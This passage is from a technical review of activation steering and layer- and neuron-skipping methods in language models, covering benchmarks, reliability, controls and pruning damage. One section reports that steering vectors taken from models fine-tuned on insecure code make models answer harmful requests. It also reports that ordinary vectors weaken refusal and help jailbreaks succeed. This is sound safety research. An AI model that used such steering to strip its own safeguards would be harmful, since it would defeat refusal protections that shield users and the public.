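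Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the SAEs lost partly because of bad labels. The public labels come from a language model that read texts on which each feature was active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead ran Gemma-2-9B over posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all.

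With these changes, features from several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting also improved, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a long machine-written label. On the concept score alone, SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting.

However, the two studies test different things. AxBench fixes the concept and tests how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features that best matched some tag, so their result shows how well good features steer, but not whether an SAE has a good feature for the concept an engineer needs. They also found that the judge gave some answers a concept score of 0 even though they were about the right topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw no clear sign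 that the judge favoured one method.

They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and grant that prompting will be hard to beat because developers train models to respond to prompts. An engineer choosing a method has no reason to care that this arguably makes the comparison unfair, since the model comes already trained to follow instructions.

### The form of a vector and the way of fitting it

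A steering method combines a form and a fitting method. The form is what the software does while the model runs, such as adding one constant vector at one layer. The fitting method is how researchers find that vector. They can subtract two averages (the difference in means), look up an SAE feature, or train the vector by gradient descent. A low score for the difference in means could come from either the form or the fitting method.

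Poor steering results do not seem to come from the use of a constant vector. In Heyman and Vandeputte's persona experiments, training the vector helped a great deal in the two Llama models, even though it was still constant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found a similar gain from training on concepts like those of AxBench. In Gemma-2-2B, a difference in means at layer 20 raised the concept score by 0.31 points out of 2, while a constant vector at the same layer, trained to make example answers more probable, raised it by 0.71.

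*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains the steering vector by preference optimisation. The training uses pairs of answers and makes the steered model more likely to give one than the other. It trains the vector both to add a concept and to suppress it. Across four sizes of Gemma model, RePS did better than ordinary training on example answers and considerably narrowed the gap with prompting.

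The results on suppression matter more in practice. If a developer writes "never mention this topic" in a prompt, users can write something that overrides it. *On representation steering* reports that RePS matched ordinary training at suppression on Gemma 2, beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models, and withstood attacks of this kind that worked against prompts. A user's text can't remove a vector that the software adds at every token. Suppression is one of the few cases in which steering does something that a prompt does unreliably.

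A method can also use more of the data's statistics without gradient descent, but this can make steering worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions computed from the same activations. They range from the plain difference in means to a direction that accounts for how activations vary within each group, which helps a probe tell the groups apart. To make the comparison fair, the experiments allowed each direction the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction always lay towards the difference-in-means end of the range. Li and colleagues similarly found that their probe direction detected true answers well but steered poorly.

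Ordinary training and RePS both adjust a vector until the output is right, and neither requires anyone to know what the model's heads or neurons do. So the improvements since AxBench mostly show that activations are a convenient place to fine-tune, which is useful but uses little interpretability.

### Failures behind a good average

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average but weaken it on many prompts. If it raises the score by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on another 30, the average rises by 0.55. Reporting only the average would make the vector look successful and hide its failure on those 30 prompts.

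According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector's effect on individual inputs was often inconsistent, negligible or even the opposite of the intended one, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Vectors also transferred poorly when the prompts changed.

Results vary between models as well. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Earlier papers had tried these methods on only a handful of models. The methods were DoLa, which compares the predictions of late and early layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task from worked examples into a prompt without them. Their effectiveness varied substantially between models. None of the three uses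 a difference in means between contrasting texts, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary steering vectors fail, but it does show that success on two or three models is weak evidence that a method will work on others.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report the effects of steering on individual inputs. They built a difference-in-means vector to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and measured how far it moved the model's preference between two answers on each of 128 questions. The average change was +4.23, but the seventh-lowest was −1.5, so the vector moved the preference the wrong way on at least seven questions, more than 5% of the set.

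A vector for continuing English text in French was far more reliable in the same model. Its average effect over 512 texts was 12.5, and about 95% of the texts had an effect of at least 7.2, which is still a large shift in the right direction. How reliable a vector is evidently depends on the behaviour it targets.

### Directional agreement

It would help to know in advance which vectors will be reliable. Braun looked for signs in the training activations, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One good predictor was directional agreement, which measures whether the individual pairs of texts point the same way as the average. For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation on the text that shows the behaviour minus the activation on the one that doesn't. The steering vector v is the mean of the dᵢ, and directional agreement is the average cosine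 similarity between each dᵢ and v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Take two behaviours with three pairs each, in a stream of two numbers:

| | Differences dᵢ | Mean v | Cosines with v | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1.00, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Behaviour B | (5, 0), (−1, 3), (2, −3) | (2, 0) | 1.00, −0.32, 0.55 | 0.41 |

Behaviours A and B give the same steering vector. It describes every pair for A fairly well, but for B it mainly reflects the first pair and points away from the second, so steering with it may well backfire on some prompts.

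Braun also found that steering worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were separable, forming two distinct groups along v. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested both predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separability with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. They measured success by the slope of the steering effect, or how much the preference for the intended answer rises with each unit of steering strength.

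The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with that slope overall, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Directional agreement was nearly as good, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. Because many datasets are easier than others and some layers steer better, Bhattarai and Alhanai repeated the analysis with each held constant, and the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio stayed at 0.74. A correlation of 0.76 means the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in the slope. That is enough to discard the least promising vectors before a compute-intensive search over layers and strengths, but the others still need testing.

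They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept and mixed it with other features. In this test, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that steering fails when the difference in means doesn't match the true direction. Braun suspects that the unreliable behaviours have no single direction to find. The artificial test can't show which explanation is right because it assumes that the direction exists.

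Cleaner data would fix a poorly estimated steering vector, but not a behaviour that needs different vectors in different contexts. One of Braun's results suggests the second problem. Seven wordings of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions, yet they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. If poor estimates were the main problem, we would expect changing the wording to fix some of the failures.

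Vectors whose strength varies with the context might do better on such behaviours, but Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only constant difference-in-means vectors, and only on multiple-choice questions. Their measures also describe a whole dataset, so an engineer can use them to predict that a vector will be unreliable, but not which users it will fail.

### What steering damages

AxBench checks relevance and fluency but not whether the steered model can still do mathematics or refuse a dangerous request. SteerScope, a suite by Yang and colleagues, evaluates 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models using 15 measures, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers to the same instructions, one with the concept and one without, and nearly all the methods learned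 from these pairs.

Yang and colleagues varied the steering strength and plotted the concept score against the average damage on eleven of the measures. The two generally rose together. No activation method, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The strongest activation method was Heyman and Vandeputte's, with trained vectors and token-specific strengths at all layers. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and did damage averaging 12% of each measure's range.

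That method beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, so the two benchmarks appear to give conflicting results on whether steering has caught up. They differ because AxBench gives credit for expressing the concept strongly but doesn't measure most of the damage steering does.

The results below, for Gemma-2-2B, come from a test of whether steering learned in English still works when the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Relevance is the judge's score out of 2 for answering the instruction, and the last column gives the share of the improvement in the AxBench score that survives the change of language:

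| Method | Concept gain in English | Relevance lost in English | Relevance lost in other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Trained vectors, token-specific strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Trained constant vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 57% |
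| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

RePS produced nearly as much of the concept as the tailored prompt but lost over four times as much relevance. In other languages, most methods kept mentioning the concept but drifted further from the question. A developer who checked only for the concept would miss this loss of relevance. The table also shows that the effect of prompting depends on the prompt, since a fixed template reduced relevance about as much as LoRA did.

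Training and token-specific strengths thus address the complaint that steering is too weak, but they haven't removed the side effects. A trained method usually does less damage than a difference in means when both produce the same amount of the concept. The difference in means needs less data, though. It kept much of its effect with only a few examples, while the token-specific method needed many more to approach its best results.

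Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the gains vanished or turned into losses, so they came from the particular direction and not from just any small disturbance. The steered concepts probably overlap with other abilities inside the model. This overlap also limits how much tuning the strength can help, because even weak steering affects more than the intended concept.

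These comparisons have limits. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the average weights fluency and mathematics equally, so a developer who cares about only one might rank the methods differently. Some steering methods did beat prompting on particular abilities. Steering also has a strength setting, which prompts lack, so it remains attractive to someone who wants a very strong effect and can accept the damage.

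### Whether the direction deserves the credit

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors have little effect, they attribute the steering vector's effect to the concept it is meant to represent. Li and colleagues did this for truthfulness and found that a random direction had almost no effect. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so a random vector may disturb the model too little to serve as a control.

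Luo and colleagues therefore matched the disturbance instead of the length. They scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compared their sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions of three kinds:

| Direction | Effect exceeded by only 5% of the controls | Controls that beat the real vector |
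|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, but within the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Average of the same pairs, with the sign of each flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector's effect was 4.23, while random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of it. About a quarter of the apparent success therefore required no information about sycophancy. The different task and model may explain some of the difference from Li and colleagues' result, but the fairer dose is also a plausible reason.

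The random sign-flip control reverses some of the pair differences before averaging them, which keeps the texts and the arithmetic but destroys the labels. The steering vector failed the registered test against this control, with a p-value of 0.016 when the test required one below 0.01. Luo and colleagues then found a weakness in the control. If the differences for all the pairs lay along one line, flipping some signs and averaging would give a shorter vector on the same line, possibly reversed, and scaling it up to the matched dose would restore the original or its reverse. The flips therefore remove less of the vector's direction when the pairs agree more. All four controls that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it, so they were close copies.

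Among all 960 directions, the effect grew with similarity to the real vector, but it levelled off early. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3, more than 70 degrees away, had 73% of the effect, and those at 0.5 had 85%. Reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90. The direction therefore matters, but many other directions would work nearly as well. This is more evidence for Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that successful steering doesn't identify a unique vector, although these results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

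Luo and colleagues ran a simpler and more informative test of this kind of vector. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right, and scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways each. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the score a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. Although the vector seemed to make the models more truthful, it had mostly made them more likely to disagree with the user.

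Three people also rated short written answers from both models. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. Qwen gained less than 2 points, although it had the only favourable result in the scored test. Luo and colleagues had also planned to use a language model to judge a larger set, but its ratings agreed too poorly with the human ones, so they drew no firm conclusions from them.

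The vector for switching to French passed the strict test in both models, and one for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes depend on the assumption that the sign flips are fair, and a small departure from that assumption would undo them.

### Steering towards a letter

A vector can also encode the format of the training questions. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They presented the labels as options A, B and C, in that order, and computed difference-in-means vectors at the token just before the answer. A vector that pushes from "taboo" towards "expected" might encode either the idea of expected behaviour or a preference for C over A.

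To find out, they kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. The table gives the average shift in log-likelihood for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
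| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The vectors appear to work with the original letters, but with any other assignment they mainly push towards the old letter, and in two cases they push away from the intended meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, the effect weakened but still favoured the symbol in the same place in the series.

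They traced the letter effect to a small part of each vector. They used gradients to find the few directions in activation space that most affect the choice between option letters. The part of the vector along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length and retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector retained 1.0%. When they instead recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, the letter effect fell by 98%.

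Fitting a vector more closely to the score wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse. When Gao and colleagues built a vector directly from the gradients of the letter choice, it followed the letters about twice as strongly as the difference-in-means vector did. Varying the letters in the test, as they did, takes little effort and exposes this problem.

This fault did not appear on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, where the vectors followed the meaning under all five reassignments. The layer may be part of the reason, since those experiments steered at middle layers, while the NormBank results come from steering about three quarters of the way through the model. In a comparison of layers on NormBank, the vectors followed the letter more than the meaning only after the model's midpoint. The examples also differed, since the moral judgements, unlike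 the NormBank examples, did not come in pairs that shared a setting.

Gao and colleagues also tested the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2, comparing multiple-choice scores with free answers. The hallucination vector worked in both. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but none in free answers, while the sycophancy vector failed on the multiple-choice test but made free answers more sycophantic. Choosing between these two vectors by multiple-choice score would therefore have selected the one that didn't work in free answers. Three judge models scored the free answers, and here their ratings agreed closely with human ones.

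The findings on directional agreement need the same check. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured success by which of the given answers the model chose. A vector that captures a feature of the format could separate the two groups cleanly and change that choice without changing what the model would write.

### Misalignment induced by steering

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can produce the same change. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code, computed the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models, and added a multiple of it to the original models' activations during inference.

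They then gave each version a set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT and counted the answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
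| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

A second set of harmful requests showed the same pattern. The steered models also included irrelevant code in their answers less often than the fine-tuned ones did, which would make the harm harder to spot. As a control, Cao and colleagues made vectors from models they had fine-tuned on secure code, and these vectors caused no comparable increase.

Cao and colleagues took the vector from a model they had deliberately made unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary vector for tone or format makes a model unsafe. They also amplified the vector before adding it, which makes it less striking that steering beat fine-tuning. Both test sets consist of plainly harmful requests, so the experiment mostly measured the loss of refusal. Earlier work distinguished this from emergent misalignment, pointing to models that still refuse such requests but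 give disturbing answers to innocent questions.

As steering strength increased in Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to zero. By then only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the model had become useless rather than safe. The most damaged version would therefore have passed a safety test that counted harmful answers without checking coherence.

Two other studies that Cao and colleagues cite matter more to developers with harmless aims. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that random vectors and SAE features can weaken refusal. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues found that vectors for useful purposes, such as answering in JSON or refusing fewer innocent questions, made jailbreaks succeed more often. Conditional steering would help, because software that adds the JSON vector only when a request calls for JSON would not weaken the model's defences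 on other requests. But an attacker can also ask for JSON, which would switch on the vector for a request the model ought to refuse.

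## Experiments that leave out layers, heads and neurons

Ablation experiments can help engineers choose which computation to skip to make a model faster. If switching off a layer, head or neuron hardly changes the answer, software that skips it should save time with little loss of quality. Identifying these components is hard. Some have little effect when removed alone because others compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do, so removing many at once can do more harm than separate tests predict. If the choice of what to skip depends on the input, the software also has to make that choice before running the component.

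Two studies removed attention heads in 2019. Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model, which lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word, were removed last. Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig found that some layers could work with a single head. Removing heads is less promising in Llama-3.1-8B because the MLP blocks hold most of the weights, so later work has concentrated on larger savings.

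### Removing whole layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, remove entire layers. They rank the layers by a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is a token's residual stream as it enters the layer, and y is the stream as it leaves. The fraction is their cosine similarity, averaged over the tokens of a sample text. A layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero.

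Suppose the stream holds two numbers and enters a layer as (3, 4). If the layer adds (1, 0), the stream leaves as (4, 4). The cosine similarity is 28 / (5 × 5.66) = 0.99, so the Block Influence is 0.01. A layer that adds (2, −4) produces (5, 0), with a cosine similarity of 15 / 25 = 0.6 and a Block Influence of 0.4. The method would delete the layer that scores 0.01. But if the later layers respond mainly to the difference between the two numbers, that layer matters too, because it changed the difference from −1 to 0. Block Influence measures only the size of the change, so the score doesn't reflect this effect on later layers.

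The score also tends to fall with depth. Men and colleagues show that in a newly initialised model the stream gets longer from layer to layer, while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. If every layer added a vector of length one perpendicular to the stream, the fifth layer would score 0.11 and the twenty-fifth 0.02.

In trained models, the middle-to-late layers are indeed the easiest to remove. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish language model, reports that layers 21 to 29 are the most redundant part of Llama-2-7B. The last layer is an exception. Removing it raised the model's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Nearly all of the increase came from the MLP block, since removing only the attention block raised perplexity to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP block works as part of the token classifier. This mechanism would explain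 why their theory of depth was wrong about the last layer.

They measured speed on a version of Llama-2-7B that stores its weights at reduced precision:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU score | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.2% | 1.00 times |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.3% | 1.06 times |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.2% | 1.10 times |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.7% | 1.16 times |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.4% | 1.19 times |

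Removing nine layers left the MMLU score no lower than before but raised perplexity fivefold. In MMLU the model only has to choose one of four letters, whereas when it writes a longer text, an early error affects everything after it. On the summarisation test XSum, removing 27.1% of the layers from the full-precision model cut the score from 19.4 to 0.67. Replacing the missing layers with small MLPs and retraining raised it only to 4.89. The score of the larger Llama-2-13B fell less, from 23.45 to 17.59. The speed-up was only about half what removing nine of 32 equal layers would allow.

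Block Influence, the magnitude score that the method depends on, did better than the other rankings that Men and colleagues tried, but a score based on the relative size of each layer's output came close. Removing the deepest layers first, which uses no activations, did about as well on MMLU but gave worse perplexity.

### Stopping at a middle layer

A fixed cut removes the same layers for every token, whether it is easy or hard to predict. Early exit stops at a middle layer if the prediction for the next token is already settled, and runs the remaining layers only if it isn't. This is a direct application of the logit lens. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) points out that reading a prediction from layer 20 with the unembedding matrix gives exactly the output of a model that stops there.

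They applied the lens to Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. On average, the model needed 23.45 of its 32 layers to reach its final prediction for a token. Even a perfect stopping rule that took no time to run would therefore save only about 26% of the computation. The predictions also weren't stable. For one token, the lens gave "range" as early as layer 7, something else between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" again. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which seems easy to predict, needed all 32 layers.

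Elhoushi and colleagues responded by training the model further while skipping layers at random, more often towards the end of the network. They also trained it to predict the next token from the output of earlier layers, using the same unembedding matrix for every layer. In Llama-2-7B, this reduced layer 16's perplexity on Wikipedia from 1,900 to 8.12 and left the last layer's near 4.3.

On Natural Questions, the trained model still answered only 4.1% of questions correctly with half its layers, compared with 23.2% with all of them. LayerSkip therefore uses speculative decoding, in which the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them all in one pass. If 8 of 32 layers draft four tokens and all four are right, the chip reads 4 × 8 + 24 = 56 layers' worth of weights instead of 4 × 32 = 128. The measured speed-ups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the model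 and task.

The checking step preserves the retrained model's answers, which may be worse than the original model's. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score with all layers fell from 66.5% to 60.5% after the extra training. The logit lens helped diagnose the problem by showing how little computation the original model could save, but ordinary training produced most of the later gain.

### Skipping layers for many users

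Early exit gets harder when a server handles several requests together. A token that stops early has no keys or values in the deeper layers, but later tokens that go deeper need to attend to it. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) leaves to future work the question of how much compute it takes to fill in the missing keys and values. It recommends measuring speed with a realistic stopping rule instead of one that depends on having the right answer in advance.

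Batching also removes most of the saving in memory traffic. If each token has a 90% chance of stopping early, all 16 tokens in a batch do so only 19% of the time. In the other 81% of steps, the chip still has to read the deep layers. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, tested several ways of handling such disagreements on a LayerSkip version of Llama-2-13B. The table shows accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, with 64 requests at a time except in the second row:

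| Rule | Tokens that exit early | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 0% | 46.8% |
| Each request runs alone | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| The batch exits if every token is ready | 0.1% | 46.2% |
| The batch exits if most tokens are ready | 91.9% | 13.2% |
| DREX | 50% | 44.0% |

Letting a batch exit early only when all its tokens are ready saves nothing, and going by the majority ruins the answers because it makes tokens exit that need the deep layers. DREX makes those tokens wait at the exit layer and, every few steps, runs the deep layers once for all of them. If 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way through, a seven-step cycle reads the first quarter of the weights seven times and the rest once, or 2.5 full readings. Each request generates an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 5.2 tokens per cycle, so decoding is about 2.1 times as fast. DREX can also let a waiting request continue from the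 token predicted at the exit layer and check that token later.

With artificial exits at a 90% rate and 40% of the guesses correct, Xuting Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 2.22 to 2.24 times on Llama-2-70B. With real LayerSkip models, decoding news summaries was 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, and the summaries scored within 1.4 points of the full model's on a measure of word overlap. EAGLE, which uses a separately trained drafting component, gave a smaller speed-up on its own base models. But existing models reach the 90% exit rate only with a large loss of quality, so the higher speed-ups are what the software could achieve with a better model.

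*vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) uses FlexiDepth, which adds small trained routers to the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B. The routers let each token skip individual layers and still reach the end of the network. Tokens skip 8 of the 32 layers on average, but in a standard generation loop the routing took longer than the skipped layers would have. As a result, FlexiDepth decoded 21.0% more slowly than the original model for one request and 14.6% more slowly for eight.

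vSkipper runs the same routers inside SGLang, a serving engine. At each layer it groups the tokens that need the full computation and sends the others through a small adapter, which still writes their keys and values. In most decoding steps the chip must read the layer's weights anyway, so a token that skips the layer saves only the reading of its KV cache. Da and colleagues calculate that this repays the fixed cost of routing on an A100 only when the cache holds more than about 158,000 tokens, or some 20 GB. With less in the cache, vSkipper switches the skipping off.

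Near the server's maximum load, the average response time fell by 36.8% on mathematics problems, 13.6% on reasoning tasks and a statistically uncertain 4.0% on conversational questions. At three quarters of the maximum load, it fell by only 4.6% to 8.0%. A small gain in capacity shortens queues considerably on a nearly full server, so a better guide to the saving is probably the increase in completed requests under overload, which was 11.3% for mathematics and 7.4% for reasoning. The tests fixed the length of every answer, but FlexiDepth's answers otherwise differ in length from the original model's, which could add to the gain or cancel some of it.

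Neither system needs an explanation of what the layers do. Da and colleagues ran vSkipper with policies that choose at random which tokens skip a layer. The speed depends on how many tokens skip, while the choice of tokens affects only the quality of the answers.

### Predicting the heads and neurons a token needs

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) skipped parts of each layer. They ran OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, and recorded which heads and neurons produced large outputs for a given text. They then ran it again with only those. The model could do without up to 80% of its heads and 95% of its MLP neurons and still make similar predictions. It needed different parts for different texts, so an engineer could not permanently remove the parts that one text left unused. The paper calls this contextual sparsity.

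The experiment saves no time by itself, because it needs a full run to find out what to skip. Deja Vu predicts the choice instead:

1. Engineers run the full model on sample texts and record which heads and neurons have large outputs.
2. For each block, they train a small two-layer network to predict this list from the residual stream.
3. During inference, the small network selects the heads and neurons, and the chip reads only their weights.
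4. The software makes each prediction one block ahead, while the chip is still working on the current block.

Predicting ahead matters because an MLP block takes only 0.2 milliseconds to run, while standard search methods took at least 4 milliseconds to find the right neurons. It works because the residual stream changes slowly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between one layer of OPT-175B and the next. When the software skips a head for a token, it saves a copy of that token's residual stream so it can compute the missing keys and values if they are needed for a later token.

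Deja Vu could leave out up to 75% of the weights without losing accuracy on a range of tasks. At that level, it generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised software, with one request running on eight A100s. It was not four times as fast because about 8 of the 40 milliseconds that the full model takes per token go to communication between chips and other work that Deja Vu does not reduce. Cutting the other 32 milliseconds by three quarters would bring the total down to 16, which limits the speedup to 2.5 times.

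OPT is an unusually easy case. Its neurons use an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, and skipping a neuron with an activation of zero changes nothing. Newer models use smoother functions. In Llama models, an input of −1 gives −0.27 where ReLU would give 0, and the model multiplies this by another number before the neuron writes to the stream, so skipping the neuron introduces an error. Zichang Liu and colleagues could leave out 85% of the MLP neurons in OPT-175B but left out only 30% in BLOOM, another open model, and they attribute the difference to BLOOM's activation function. Measurements of Gemma 3 by inneratom-ai suggest that newer models may still have many neurons that could be skipped on each token, but a system would have to identify them quickly and in advance.

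Larger batches also reduce the gain, as with any method that picks different neurons for different tokens. If each request used a random 5% of the neurons, eight requests would together use 34% of them, and 32 requests would use 81%. The paper reports that the number of neurons used grows more slowly than the batch, and takes this as a sign that requests share many neurons. The number would also grow more slowly than the batch if the choices were random (34% is less than 8 × 5%), so this alone is weak evidence of sharing. Grouping similar requests might help, but the reported speed-ups are for single requests.

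Deja Vu chooses heads and neurons by the size of their outputs, which is again a magnitude score. However, its engineering uses the finding that the residual stream changes slowly across layers. If the stream changed quickly, the predictions would have to wait for each block to finish, and much of the speed-up would disappear.

### Pruning damage inside a known circuit

All these methods judge the shortened model by its outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined the inside as well, using GPT-2 small and the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them at random or by the size of their weights. This produced twelve damaged models, which they did not retrain. Some of the results:

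| What they removed | Perplexity | Right name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 94.8% | 2.94 |
| 30% of heads, smallest weights | 23.4 | 51.4% | 0.20 |
| 30% of heads, random | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 |
| 30% of neurons, by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 102.1 | 35.6% | −0.90 |
| 70% of neurons, by weight size | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 |

A negative logit difference means that the model prefers "John". To find out why, Faumi and Sumanathilaka split the difference into the direct contributions of the heads. Removing half the heads by weight size removed the name movers, so their contribution became exactly zero. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but the name movers' contribution changed from +3.58 to −1.10. One name mover was still copying a name, but it now copied the wrong one, giving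 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary".

Activation patching showed that in all twelve models, the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from "John", lost more of their causal effect than any other group. The link from these heads to the name movers was also weaker in every reported case.

The explanation for the reversal is less certain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that pruning by size removed the largest neurons, which encode the positions and identities of names. But they describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest input weights. Unless one of these statements is a mistake, the explanation does not fit the experiment.

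Ordinary quality scores did show some of the damage. The model that most often chose the wrong name had a perplexity of 74.6, up from the original 11.5, and its accuracy on the task was 17.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Even the least damaged of the twelve models had twice the original perplexity. Perplexity was still a poor guide to this particular skill, because it ranked the model that most often chose the wrong name ahead of one with random heads removed. The study shows that perplexity can rank damaged models wrongly, but a pruned model with normal scores and a broken circuit would be a stronger case, and none of the twelve had both.

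The order of damage by component type was different for a second circuit. This circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and it relies more on MLP blocks. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%. No single rule about which type of component is safe to prune would have preserved accuracy on both tasks.

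### Super experts

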